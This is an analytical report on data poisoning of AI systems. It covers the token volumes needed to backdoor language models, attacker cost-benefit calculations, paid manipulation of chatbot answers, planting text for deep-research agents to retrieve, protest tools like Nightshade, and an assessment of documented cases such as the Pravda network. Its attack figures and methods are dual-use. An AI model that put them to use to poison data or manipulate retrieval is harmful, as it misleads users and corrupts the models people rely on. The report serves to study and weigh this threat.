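| Brand preferences, largest model | 0.1% | 52 million |
| Brand preferences, largest model | 0.001% | 520,000 |
| Gibberish that lasted through post-training | 0.001% | 1 million |
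| Leaked instructions and false beliefs | 0.1% | 100 million |
| Agent backdoor | 0.1% | 100 million |

Alber and colleagues calculated that replacing 0.001% of a 2-trillion-token training set with medical misinformation would take 40,000 articles, or 20 million tokens, according to TechSpot. The agent backdoor used 100 million tokens, five times as many. That is also about 240 times the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to train models to output gibberish.

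Zhang and colleagues argued that an attacker could realistically reach a poison rate of 0.1%. They multiplied Wikipedia's share of their training data, 4.3%, by the 6.5% success rate that Carlini and colleagues had estimated for Wikipedia edits, and got almost 0.3%. The same calculation gives about 0.004% for Dolma 3, where Wikipedia's share is far smaller.

An attacker could instead try to place the poison in comment sections. If each comment contained about 50 tokens, 100 million tokens would take 2 million comments in the finished training set. At the survival rate that Graf and colleagues estimated, the attacker would have to post around 50 million. An attacker who published longer documents on their own websites would need far fewer of them, but a crawler would have to collect them.

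## Who gains from poisoning, and when is it worth the cost?

Mei and Zhu justified their work on topic models with a point about incentives. Once a model's output affects decisions, and especially decisions about money, someone has a reason to manipulate it. Whether anyone acts on that reason depends on the price. An attacker who cares only about money should go ahead if

pV − C − qF > 0

where p is the chance that the attack works and V is the value to the attacker of all the decisions it changes. C is the cost of the attack, q is the chance that someone catches the attacker, and F is the penalty.

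### One product, two attacks

A seller who earns $10 on each extra sale could try to poison either a shop's recommender or a language model that people ask for shopping advice. All the numbers in the table are invented for illustration.

| | Recommender | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | $1,000 for fake accounts | $3,000 for thousands of posts |
| Chance of success | 50% | 5% |
| Extra sales if it works | 50 a week for 10 weeks | 50 a week for 50 weeks |
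| Value if it works | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| Expected penalty | 10% of $10,000 = $1,000 | 2% of $10,000 = $200 |
| Expected gain | $500 | −$1,950 |

The seller can see whether the attack on the recommender has worked soon after its next update, and can stop paying if it hasn't. With the language model, the seller pays first and then waits, perhaps for a year, while the developer collects the text, trains the model and releases it. Ignoring the delay, the attack would break even at a 12.8% chance of success. If the seller could earn 20% a year on the money elsewhere, $25,000 received a year later would be worth about $20,800 now, and the break-even chance would rise to 15.4%.

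The chance of success against a commercial model is unknown. Planted preferences survived later training in some of the experiments described earlier and nearly vanished in others.

The cost of poisoning a language model doesn't depend on how much the attacker stands to gain. With the same costs and a 5% chance of success, the attack would be profitable on average for anyone who stood to gain more than $64,000. It therefore suits a large company or a government better than a small seller, although a large company also has more to lose if someone exposes it.

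### The market for fake reviews

Sellers already pay to manipulate ratings. For *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) sent research assistants into private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers. On an average day they found about 23 such groups, each with around 16,000 members and 568 new requests for reviews. A member bought the product, posted a five-star review and got a refund through PayPal. For about 15% of products, the seller added a commission, which averaged $6.24.

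He and colleagues worked out how many extra genuine sales a seller needs to pay for one fake review. Without a commission, the number is

(1 − λ + t + c) / (λ − c)

where λ is the seller's margin before fees as a share of the price, t is sales tax plus the PayPal fee (about 9.5%), and c is Amazon's share of each sale (8% in some categories and 15% in most others). The price itself cancels out.

A seller whose $25 product costs $15 to make earns $8 on each genuine sale after an 8% platform fee. One fake review costs the seller about $19.40, mostly for the product itself, so it takes 2.4 extra sales to recover the cost. If the product costs $20 to make, it takes 8.1. Fake reviews are thus most profitable for cheaply made products with high margins. This calculation leaves out penalties and doesn't estimate how many sales a review brings in.

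In a study by He and colleagues of about 1,500 products, the number of new reviews per week roughly doubled after sellers began recruiting fake reviewers. The average weekly rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, and the products moved up in search results and sales rankings. To check that the reviews caused the extra sales, the researchers used a short period in which Amazon deleted large numbers of reviews. Sellers who had bought reviews just before that period didn't get the usual boost in ratings, and their sales did worse than those of other buyers of fake reviews.

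Sales fell after the campaigns ended, and the share of one-star reviews rose, which suggests that many customers felt deceived. Amazon deleted about half of the reviews on these products, but too late to matter much, because deletion took more than 100 days on average and half of the campaigns lasted six days or less. The US Federal Trade Commission has sued over fake reviews, but most of the sellers the researchers could trace through US trademark records were in China, where a fine is probably harder to collect.

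Fake reviews also persuade shoppers directly, so these results overstate what a seller would gain from manipulating the ranking algorithm alone. But they show that thousands of people will help manipulate a platform's data for a few dollars per contribution.

### Paid placement in AI answers

Companies now pay for influence over chatbots too. The trade calls this generative engine optimization (GEO), after the search engine optimization that websites use to rank higher on Google. Some of it is ordinary marketing. Deccan Herald's *Chatbot marketing* describes a health software company that found chatbots had no information about some of its products and relied on websites that nobody had updated in years. Evertune, a start-up that analyses how chatbots describe companies, has more than 200 clients.

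Other services are closer to fake reviews. Mint's *How businesses are manipulating ChatGPT results* describes an agency that places praise for a client's product on at least ten websites, most of them owned by its other clients. A chatbot that searches the web then finds what looks like independent agreement. This works best for obscure products. Nick Koudas, a computer scientist quoted in the article, compares a chatbot to a human expert, who is harder to sway on a familiar subject. One client wanted to convince ChatGPT that it wasn't based in China, but the agency had to give up because major news outlets had already reported that it was.

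In China, vendors charge listed companies about 50,000 yuan (roughly $7,300) a quarter to influence what investors read when they ask an AI system about the company's earnings, according to Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026). The vendors guarantee that 80% to 90% of those investors will see the client's version. That figure is a sales claim, not a measurement, but a television demonstration showed that the basic method can work. An industry insider invented a fitness wristband with impossible features and used software to generate more than ten fake articles about it. Within days, two AI models ranked the wristband highly. The software was openly for sale on a Chinese e-commerce site, according to China Media Project (2026).

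Nobody seems to know how much companies spend on these services. Yicai Global's *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks* cites an estimate of $5.1 billion for China in 2025 and a forecast of $91.9 billion by 2030. Caixin Global cites another forecast that puts the GEO market at only $7.3 billion in 2031.

The abuse of GEO, which Chinese media call "AI poisoning", works mainly through retrieval and usually leaves the model unchanged. Caixin Global uses the 250-document experiment by Souly and colleagues to show how serious the problem is, but that experiment concerned documents in a training set. It doesn't show how many web pages it takes to change an answer that a chatbot looks up.

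### Politics, fraud and sabotage

A political actor gains from an attack if it changes opinions or votes. A government can wait years for a result and has little to fear from a foreign court, so it may accept delay and uncertainty that would deter a shopkeeper. Researchers suspect the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites, of poisoning training data for political ends.

Political attackers can also make their task easier by targeting a language with little text online. Graf and colleagues point out that the same number of posts then makes up a larger share of the training data. This matters most for claims about well-known subjects, where poisoned posts compete with honest text. Developers who publish their data sources and filtering tools also make attacks easier to prepare, though Graf and colleagues say how much this could help attackers is still unclear.

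Evasion, which means disguising a message to get past a filter, is usually cheaper for fraudsters than poisoning the filter. If disguising each message costs one cent and poisoning the filter costs $500, poisoning is cheaper only for someone who sends more than 50,000 messages before the operator repairs the filter. A fraudster can also test a disguise immediately. Poisoning makes more sense when a filter retrains automatically on whatever it receives, because delivering the poison can then cost almost nothing.

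Competitors have a reason to damage each other, but He and colleagues explain why sellers rarely buy bad reviews of a rival's product. The reviewer has to buy the product, and the rival keeps the money. For a $25 product, each review costs the attacker about $27, compared with $19.40 in the earlier example. The attacker also shares the benefit with the rival's other competitors. If the rival loses 90 sales and those customers divide evenly among nine other sellers, the attacker gains only ten.

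Sabotage is more attractive when there are only two competitors. A contractor who stops a customer from seeing the only rival bid, as in Nelson and colleagues' spam-filter attack, may win the whole contract. Sabotage is also cheaper when the attacker doesn't have to buy anything from the rival. Some GEO vendors in Caixin Global's article plant damaging information about their clients' competitors.

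### Poisoning as protest

Some people poison data because they object to how AI companies use their work. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding et al., 2023) describes a program that alters images so that an image generator trained on them learns the wrong meaning of a word. The generator might, for example, draw a cat when someone asks for a dog.

The method resembles the clean-label attack of Shafahi and colleagues. The program makes tiny changes to a photo of a dog until an image generator extracts nearly the same features from it as from a generated picture of a cat. The caption still looks correct, but the generator learns to associate the word "dog" with the features of a cat.

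The attack needs few images because most words appear in only a tiny part of the training data. In one dataset of 600 million captioned images, over 92% of nouns were each linked to less than 0.04% of the images. Shan and colleagues trained one generator from scratch on a million images and updated three existing ones, including Stable Diffusion XL, with 100,000 new images each. With 50 poisoned images, the attack on a chosen word succeeded 70% to 80% of the time, and with 200 it succeeded more than 84% of the time. Attacks using images with plainly false captions had needed 500 to 1,000.

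The damage also spread to related words such as "puppy" and "husky", and it lasted. A model poisoned with 500 images still failed 84% of the time after training on another 200,000 clean ones.

These numbers depend on the size of the training set. In the model trained from scratch, the number of poisoned images needed grew in proportion to the number of clean images related to the word, and averaged about 2% of them. The existing generators had already learned from an average of 986,000 clean images per word. If the same 2% held, poisoning one word while training such a model from scratch would take nearly 20,000 images. The attack on the existing generators needed far fewer because the developer was only making a small update.

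The same caution applies to the most dramatic result. Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 words with 100 images each, and Stable Diffusion XL then did badly even on prompts unrelated to those words. The 25,000 poisoned images made up about a fifth of the data in the update.

Shan and colleagues present Nightshade as a deterrent. Artists can ask companies not to collect their images, but companies can ignore the request and artists can't easily find out. If scraped images might damage a model, a developer has a reason to respect the request or pay for a licence. Even a developer who detected the altered images would presumably leave them out, which is what the artist wanted. Nightshade had 250,000 downloads in its first five days.

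Whether the threat of poisoning deters developers from scraping depends on how much damage they expect and how cheaply they can avoid it. If a scraped image is worth one cent to a developer and artists have poisoned one image in a thousand, each poisoned image has to do about $10 of damage to make scraping unprofitable. A developer who can clean the images cheaply has even less reason to stop.

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that detects images altered with Nightshade and removes the alterations. According to the University of Cambridge, it identified Nightshade images with 99.98% accuracy and cleaned them so that developers could train on them. This undermines the argument that detection alone would protect artists, and people who rely on Nightshade may publish work they would otherwise have kept offline. However, LightShed learned from publicly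 available examples of altered images, so a new method of altering images might work until someone adapted LightShed to it.

Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, has a broader aim. On its website, the project describes machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and declares that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". It gives website owners links to hide in their pages, which lead AI crawlers to faulty data. Futurism reports that this data is code with logic errors and other bugs. The project's members, who reportedly work for major US AI companies, argue that regulation can't stop a technology that has already spread around the world.

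Much of this material might get through filters, as the faulty code in *Anti-AI in the Wild* did. Volume is the bigger obstacle, because general damage to a model depends on the poison's share of the training data. A few hundred websites would hardly affect a training set drawn from millions, and it isn't clear how many have joined.

Nightshade poses little risk to a developer who leaves out the work of artists who object, whereas Poison Fountain targets anyone who trains on the web. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns that the damage may fall on hospitals, banks and government agencies, whose systems often rely on narrower data and fewer checks. Someone who believes that advanced AI threatens humanity could consider that harm acceptable if it slows AI development. But the largest companies can afford the best filtering, so a successful campaign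 might hurt their smaller competitors more and leave the leaders further ahead.

### Planting content for retrieval

Someone who wants to change a chatbot's answers often doesn't need to poison its training data. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied agents that answer a question by running many web searches and writing a report with sources. They put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open systems. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites such as Reddit and YouTube, where anyone can post, and the same pages kept coming up for different questions about a topic.

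The researchers then added about 13 words promoting an invented product or service to the search result for one such page. They did this by intercepting the agents' searches, so nothing false appeared on the live web. An agent can repeat the planted text only if it retrieves the page, so

share of reports affected = P(page retrieved) × P(product named, if page retrieved)

| System | Page retrieved | Product named, if page retrieved | Product named, all reports |
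| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The last column is the relevant one for an attacker. Results varied by topic. For example, an invented restaurant was easier to promote than an invented cryptocurrency. In a separate test with 460 questions about medical supplements, Co-STORM recommended a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports.

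Some of the test conditions helped the attacker. Zhang and colleagues chose the page each system had retrieved most often, which a real attacker would have to guess from similar searches. Moderators had no chance to delete the text, and all three systems wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. The researchers didn't attack commercial agents, which differ widely in how often they cite user-written pages. Such pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% of those from OpenAI's Deep Research.

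*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) tested the same idea on the live web with ten harmless, made-up topics. The researchers published three posts about each topic and asked ten AI search services about them every day for a week. The most detailed result is for an abstract concept, which about 35% of the 210 answers picked up. Southern (2026) reports in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that four services that search the English-language web cited the concept within a week, but most of the other topics had little success on those services. An invented name has no competing pages, so a real product in a crowded market would be harder to promote.

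| | Recommender poisoning | Language-model poisoning | Content for retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First effect | At the next update | After the next model's release | Within days in live tests |
| Can the attacker adjust it? | Yes, after each update | Only for a later model | Yes, by asking the chatbot and editing the page |
| What ends it | Removing the fake accounts and retraining | Repairing or replacing the model | Removing the page, or a fall in its search ranking |

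The seller in the earlier example would probably do best by poisoning retrieval. If the posts cost $100 and the expected penalty is $200, the attack breaks even at an average of 30 extra sales. Poisoning the language model would take an average of 320 extra sales to break even.

Poisoning the training data still has advantages over planting pages for a model to find when it searches. It can affect answers that the model gives without searching, its effect can outlast the poisoned page, and it can plant a backdoor. If a model stays in use for years, a single success could be worth more to an attacker than a long series of planted pages. But developers often replace their models, and the attacker then has to get the poison into the next training set too.

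A page written to influence retrieval can also end up in a training crawl, at no extra cost to the attacker. A handful of posts is unlikely to change a model by itself, but a company that pays for thousands of them every year to influence search results could poison a future model without intending to.

### Who pays when a developer checks too little

A developer that checks its training data pays the full cost of the checks, while much of the loss from poisoning falls on other people. Suppose $1 million of extra checks would prevent an expected $5 million of harm, but only 10% of that harm would fall on the developer. The checks are worth it for society, but the developer would spend $1 million to save $500,000, so it has a reason to skip them.

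An organisation has more reason to prevent poisoning when it both trains the model and relies on it. A company that trains its own spam filter loses business if poisoning makes the filter block customers' emails. With a shopping recommender, the customer gets the bad product and an honest competitor loses the sale, while the platform still collects its commission. Amazon earned $2 on each $25 purchase in a category with an 8% commission, even when the buyer was a paid reviewer. He et al. note that a platform can profit from fake reviews in the short run but risks losing the trust its business depends on.

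Language models put even more distance between the people who check the data and the people who rely on it. A hospital that buys a medical assistant built on someone else's model usually can't inspect that model's training data. Some of the checking also falls to people with no connection to the developer. After an early version of the deep-research study became public, moderators of several online communities told Zhang and colleagues that they had seen posts meant to manipulate AI answers, and the moderators changed their rules to deal with these posts.

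Reputation gives developers some reason to guard against poisoning. Tencent filters the sources for its Yuanbao chatbot in several layers, and Alibaba is testing a fact-checking feature for its Qwen model, according to Caixin Global. But Chinese law does not yet settle who is liable for manipulated answers. Zhao Binghao, a law professor quoted in the same article, recommends higher penalties and shared responsibility. Higher penalties do little if attackers aren't caught, so making developers bear more of the loss would probably do more to encourage careful checking. That burden would be heaviest for small developers, who have the least money for checking.

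## What poisoning has been documented outside the laboratory?

Poisoning counts as successful only if someone planted or altered data on purpose, a developer trained a model on it, and the model changed as a result. The fake reviews that sellers bought for their Amazon products come close, since those products rose in the rankings, but shoppers who read the reviews may have caused part of the rise. No public case involving a spam filter, a malware detector or a language model clearly meets all three conditions.

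| Case | Planted on purpose? | Used in training? | Changed the model? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False "not spam" reports at Gmail, 2017–18 | Yes | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Mutated ransomware files on VirusTotal | Probably | Claimed, without published evidence | Not shown |
| Abuse of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, 2016 | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Pravda network of pro-Russian websites | Probably | Pages are in a public web archive | Not shown |
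| Chinese state media | Apparently not to influence AI | Almost certainly | Probably |

### False reports and doctored files

Gmail users can mark messages in their spam folder as not spam, and a filter that learns from such reports is vulnerable to label flipping. Bursztein (2018), writing from Google, says in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report huge amounts of spam as legitimate. He counts at least four large campaigns between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

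Mass false "not spam" reports are good evidence of intent to poison the filter, because they have hardly any other use. But Bursztein calls the campaigns attempts and doesn't report that the filter let more spam through. Gmail also combined several classifiers with a reputation system, so an attacker who shifted one classifier might not have changed what reached people's inboxes.

Researchers at the security company McAfee found a set of ransomware samples with the same compile time on VirusTotal, a service where anyone can upload a file and see whether dozens of antivirus products flag it as malicious. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, someone had used a program that rewrites code to turn one file into many variants, some of which wouldn't run. Several antivirus vendors still classified the variants as ransomware. MITRE, a US research organisation, concluded in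 its case study that the variants had poisoned the data used to train detectors, according to the copy in Hack Liberty's *added VirusTotal case-study*.

That conclusion goes further than the reported facts. The variants shared 74% to 98% of their code, and a detector that flags a near-copy of known ransomware may be working as intended. New mistakes on other files after the detectors had retrained would be better evidence of poisoning. Nobody has identified the uploader, and a criminal who was only testing which variants escaped detection would have left much the same traces.

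In 2015, Reuters reported that two former employees of the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky had accused its engineers of injecting bad code into common PC files and uploading them anonymously to VirusTotal, so that rival products would flag the harmless originals. Kaspersky denied this, SecurityWeek reported. According to iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, the company said that an unknown party had tricked Kaspersky itself in November 2012 into classifying files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam as malicious.

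If Kaspersky's account of 2012 is right, someone deliberately manipulated a commercial malware detector. This may not have been data poisoning, because an antivirus product can flag a file without using a trained model, either because an analyst wrote a rule or because the vendor copied another company's verdict. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues have since shown how the same technique could affect a trained model. They added tiny malicious patterns to harmless software so that antivirus products mislabeled it, which contaminated the data that other detectors learn from.

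### How much did Tay learn?

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked with people on Twitter. Users got it to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets. The company blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability.

Microsoft's apology for its chatbot Tay didn't explain how the attack on it worked, though people often cite Tay as a classic case of data poisoning. According to PCWorld, many observers believed that users gave Tay phrases to repeat with the command "repeat after me" and that it then added them to its vocabulary. Repeating a phrase on request requires no learning, so screenshots of Tay doing it are weak evidence that it learned from the attackers. Offensive replies to people who had taken no part in the attack would be better evidence.

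Microsoft's staff may have written some of Tay's other replies. According to the AI Incident Database, Tay gave different people almost identical answers about Gamergate, an online harassment campaign, and journalists at *The Washington Post* and Gizmodo suspected that someone had edited or hard-coded them. Tay's output may therefore have mixed copied, learned and hand-written text, and nobody outside Microsoft knows in what proportions.

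### The Pravda network

The most discussed case today is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed more than 190 of these sites in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat, and researchers now call them the Pravda network. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on training a multilingual language model, cites a count of over 3.6 million articles in 2024, or almost 10,000 a day. Pulse-Z cites figures from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, of about 6,000 a day in 2024 and as many as 23,000 a day later.

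Hardly anyone reads the sites. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, found them so awkward for people to use that it concluded they were probably meant for machines. It coined the term "LLM grooming" for mass-producing false stories to manipulate the output of large language models (LLMs). The term covers stories that a model retrieves when answering as well as those in its training data, so only some LLM grooming is data poisoning.

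Low readership suggests, but doesn't prove, that the network's operators had AI in mind, because a contractor paid by volume might also publish millions of articles that nobody reads. Leaked documents from another Russian operation are more explicit about AI. In *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, Baker and Bengani (2026) examined 73 files for Bloomberg. The files apparently came from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under US, UK and EU sanctions for supporting Kremlin disinformation.

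The files describe plans for Wikipedia-style reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks to influence search engines and chatbots. A planning document on Germany mentions 200,000 finished web pages and sets monthly targets of editing 100 articles and "training" six AI platforms with them. "Training" may be meant loosely, since an outsider can't directly train a company's chatbot.

Most of the files carry no company logo, but European officials and researchers told Bloomberg they believed the files were genuine. Baker and Bengani also used historical internet records to confirm that 42 websites shown in the files' screenshots had existed, almost all at one Russian address. They found three Wikipedia-style sites about Armenia, which the hosting company suspended two days after the country's June 2026 election.

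The leak is strong evidence of intent, but a plan with monthly targets doesn't show that the targets were met or that any model changed. Such companies also have a reason to impress their clients. According to one internal assessment, a false story about the Ukrainian president received 86 million views, only 10 million of which came from the operation's own contractors.

### Did the pages reach a model?

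DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, searched Common Crawl for Pravda pages for *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). The archive held 37 articles from the English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The sites publish directories that help crawlers find every article.

A single release of Common Crawl has around 2 billion items, so even if all 40,000 articles had been in the same release, they would have made up only 0.002% of it. DFRLab cites the 250-document experiment by Souly and colleagues, but that experiment used a rare trigger, so it is a poor guide to claims about a widely covered war.

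A text's presence in the archive also doesn't show that a model was trained on it. DFRLab therefore tested a model directly. It gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that has only been pretrained, the first sentence of an article and checked whether the model could reproduce the rest. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so the test provided no evidence about the network itself.

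The results for older propaganda were mixed. The model reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model couldn't reproduce articles from Reliable Russian News, part of an influence operation called Doppelgänger, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. A set of pro-Chinese sites loaded their text using code that Common Crawl doesn't run, so the archive had saved empty pages.

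DFRLab correctly concludes that archiving an article doesn't guarantee that a model will be trained on it. But models mostly memorise text that is repeated often in their training data, so a model that can't reproduce an article may still have been trained on it. Checking whether a model can reproduce a text can therefore confirm that the text was in the training data, but can rarely rule it out.

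### Grooming or data voids?

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, made the Pravda network famous by reporting that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, object that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of questions or the rules it used to classify answers. They also say that NewsGuard used obscure questions designed to get around safety filters, and that it counted some answers as repeating a claim even though they had flagged it as disinformation.

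Data voids have been proposed as a simpler explanation. A data void is a topic on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches the web for such a topic finds whatever exists, which may be a Pravda page, even if no one has tampered with the model.

To test this, Alyukov and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 13 questions in April 2025. They asked each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Of those 34, 14 were answers to NewsGuard's five questions, and 20 were answers to five questions about details found only in Pravda articles. None were answers to the three questions about widely debunked claims.

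The citations are good evidence of retrieval, since a chatbot that links to a page has normally just looked it up. But the concentration on obscure topics is weaker evidence against poisoned training data than Alyukov and colleagues suggest, because planted text should also affect training most on topics where there is little genuine text.

Only four of the 21 false answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim, so the other 17 or so must have had another origin. Gemini gave about 14 of the false answers, while nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. The chatbots may have found the claims on other sites, learned them in training, or agreed with the question. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule out invented answers.

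Data voids and deliberate manipulation can also occur together. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the network targets voids, because it translates pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately, including stories that Western media cover. But a network that republishes everything will still fill many voids.

### The measurements of late 2026

Janis Sārts, who directs NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, said in September 2026 that someone had most likely poisoned language models on purpose ahead of Latvia's parliamentary election. His staff had asked several models more than 50 questions. Russian propaganda had influenced up to 40% of the answers in Russian but very few in Latvian, and a test in another country had found no such effect, according to Jauns.lv's *Sārts brīdina*.

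The centre's full study reached a different conclusion two months later. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) counted how many of 18,263 answers about the election from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI Search and Google AI Overviews cited at least one source that a hostile state owned or influenced. It did the same for Sweden's 2026 election.

| Language of the question | Latvian election | Swedish election |
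| --- | --- | --- |
| Russian | 34.6% | 20.9% |
| English | 9.8% | At most 0.6% |
| The country's own language | 4.0% | At most 0.6% |

Russian-language answers often cited such sources in Sweden too, which undermines the idea of an operation aimed at Latvia. The rates for Arabic and Somali in Sweden were also at most 0.6%, so the problem was not common to all minority languages. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to how the assistants choose sources. The rate for Russian was higher in Latvia than in Sweden, probably because of Latvia's Russian-language media, which Moscow has long tried to influence.

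The Pravda network supplied only 44 of 4,531 hostile citations, or 1%, according to Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence*. The assistants much more often cited the Russian foreign ministry, the state outlet Sputnik and Ruwiki, a Russian copy of Wikipedia with pages rewritten to suit the Kremlin. Ruwiki's presence among the citations suggests that reference sites like those in the leaked plans could be more useful to a propagandist than millions of news articles.

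Citation rates also varied widely between assistants. For Russian-language questions about Latvia, Gemini cited hostile sources in 57.5% of its answers, Claude in 41.4%, Google AI Overviews in 20% and OpenAI Search in 16.8%. Wording affected the rate too, with 80% of answers citing such a source when researchers asked about discrimination against Russian speakers, compared with 56.7% when they asked neutrally about minority-language rights.

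Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found the answers generally factual, so an assistant that cites a Russian source isn't necessarily repeating a falsehood. However, only 42 of the 773 answers that drew on selected Russian state media named the outlet in the text.

Hostile citations did not increase before the election, which is evidence against a last-minute campaign to plant pages for the assistants to find. It provides almost no evidence about whether training data was poisoned, because a model's parameters stay fixed between updates, so an effect learned months earlier would not grow stronger as the vote approached.

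A second study, the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), looked only for data voids. It tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover. Each model gave 128 answers about contested or false claims.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated the claim | 70% | 71% |
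| Of those answers, presented it as true | 28% | 48% |
| Of those answers, flagged or contradicted it | 60% | 20% |

About one in five of Claude's answers and one in three of Mistral's presented a contested claim as fact. For example, Mistral answered that Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which according to GDI never happened. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation. When GDI asked Mistral the question eight times, the answers ranged from denying the capture to stating it as fact.

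The Volnoye answers almost certainly came from retrieval, because they discussed reports that were only weeks old. In another test, GDI blocked 191 sites from Claude's search. Material from those sites appeared in 30 of 34 answers without the block and in only one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other). Other pages may have repeated the same claims, or the model may have tended to agree for some other reason, and 34 answers are too few to tell.

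GDI's 70% and the 5% that Alyukov and colleagues found don't show a trend, because GDI deliberately asked only about data voids and counted claims that a model repeated with a warning. Neither figure is the chance that an ordinary user will get a false answer. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates real exposure at about 504,000 "Russian-influenced" answers about Ukraine a month in the EU. It multiplies an 18% rate from an ISD study by estimates of how many people get news from chatbots, how interested they are in Ukraine and how many questions they ask per visit.

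That rate is the estimate's weak point, because ISD counted answers that cited Russian state-attributed sources whether or not they repeated anything false. Some of its questions were also slanted in Russia's favour, and real users may ask fewer of those. But the estimate assumes that each person uses a chatbot for news only once a month, which is probably too low.

None of these audits can show whether the suspect pages affected a model through training. They test finished products that search the web, so an answer could come from pages the product has just retrieved or from its training data. To tell which, researchers would need to turn off search and compare the model with a version trained without the suspect pages, which only its developer could build.

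### State media in the training data

There is better evidence that ordinary state media has changed language models. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, compared Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training set, with articles that the Chinese government had scripted or curated. More than 3.1 million of the documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with those articles. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of the material.

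Commercial models had evidently trained on this material too. They completed a distinctive 20-word phrase from it 3% to 10% of the time when given the first ten words.

Waight and colleagues then trained Llama 2, an older open model with 13 billion parameters, on additional Chinese text, followed by standard English-language post-training. When asked in Chinese about China's government, the model trained on 6,400 government-scripted articles gave a more favourable answer than the original model nearly 80% of the time. Training on random Chinese web pages also made the answers more favourable, but less so, which suggests that the scripted articles had an effect beyond that of ordinary Chinese text.

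With commercial models, Waight and colleagues could only compare answers in different languages. Human judges found the answer in Chinese more favourable to China than the one in English in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models also gave more favourable answers about governments with less press freedom when asked in the national language. This is weaker evidence than the Llama experiment because many things differ between languages, and Waight and colleagues don't consider any one of their studies decisive.

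They compare the mechanism to data poisoning but believe the influence so far has been unintentional. The government wrote these articles for Chinese readers, and developers collected them because they were free. This shows that a state with enough text online can influence a model without hiding anything, though it isn't poisoning by the definition used here.

The balance of sources can also change when other publishers block crawlers. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found 118 million state-media articles in FineWeb and its multilingual successor. These made up 0.19% of English pages in 2025 but 17.8% of all pages in Uyghur. Among English state-media pages, the share from outlets under government control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The last jump came mostly from independent broadcasters blocking crawlers.

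### Why a successful attack could go unnoticed

Testers are unlikely to find a backdoor's trigger by accident. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, someone who tries 10,000 ordinary prompts has only a 1% chance of encountering it.

A planted preference appears more often, but it looks like an ordinary bias or mistake. If poisoning raised the share of answers that favour a product from 10% to 13%, a tester would need about 1,800 answers each from the poisoned model and a clean one to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Outsiders have no clean version to test. Security executives described a similar problem to Reuters in the Kaspersky case, since antivirus products produce false alarms for many reasons and companies often fix them after a few complaints.

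Developers can investigate further, but they have little reason to publicise what they find. The public knows about the four Gmail campaigns because a Google employee chose to describe them.

The lack of reports is more reassuring when a successful attack would be likely to come to light. Suppose someone estimates a 30% chance that a particular model has been successfully poisoned. Hearing nothing lowers that estimate to 28% if the public would learn of such an attack 10% of the time, and to 4% if the public would learn of it 90% of the time. Silence is fairly good evidence that no attack has made a popular spam filter block everyone's mail, because that would be hard to hide. It is weaker evidence against a dormant backdoor, which could stay secret for years.

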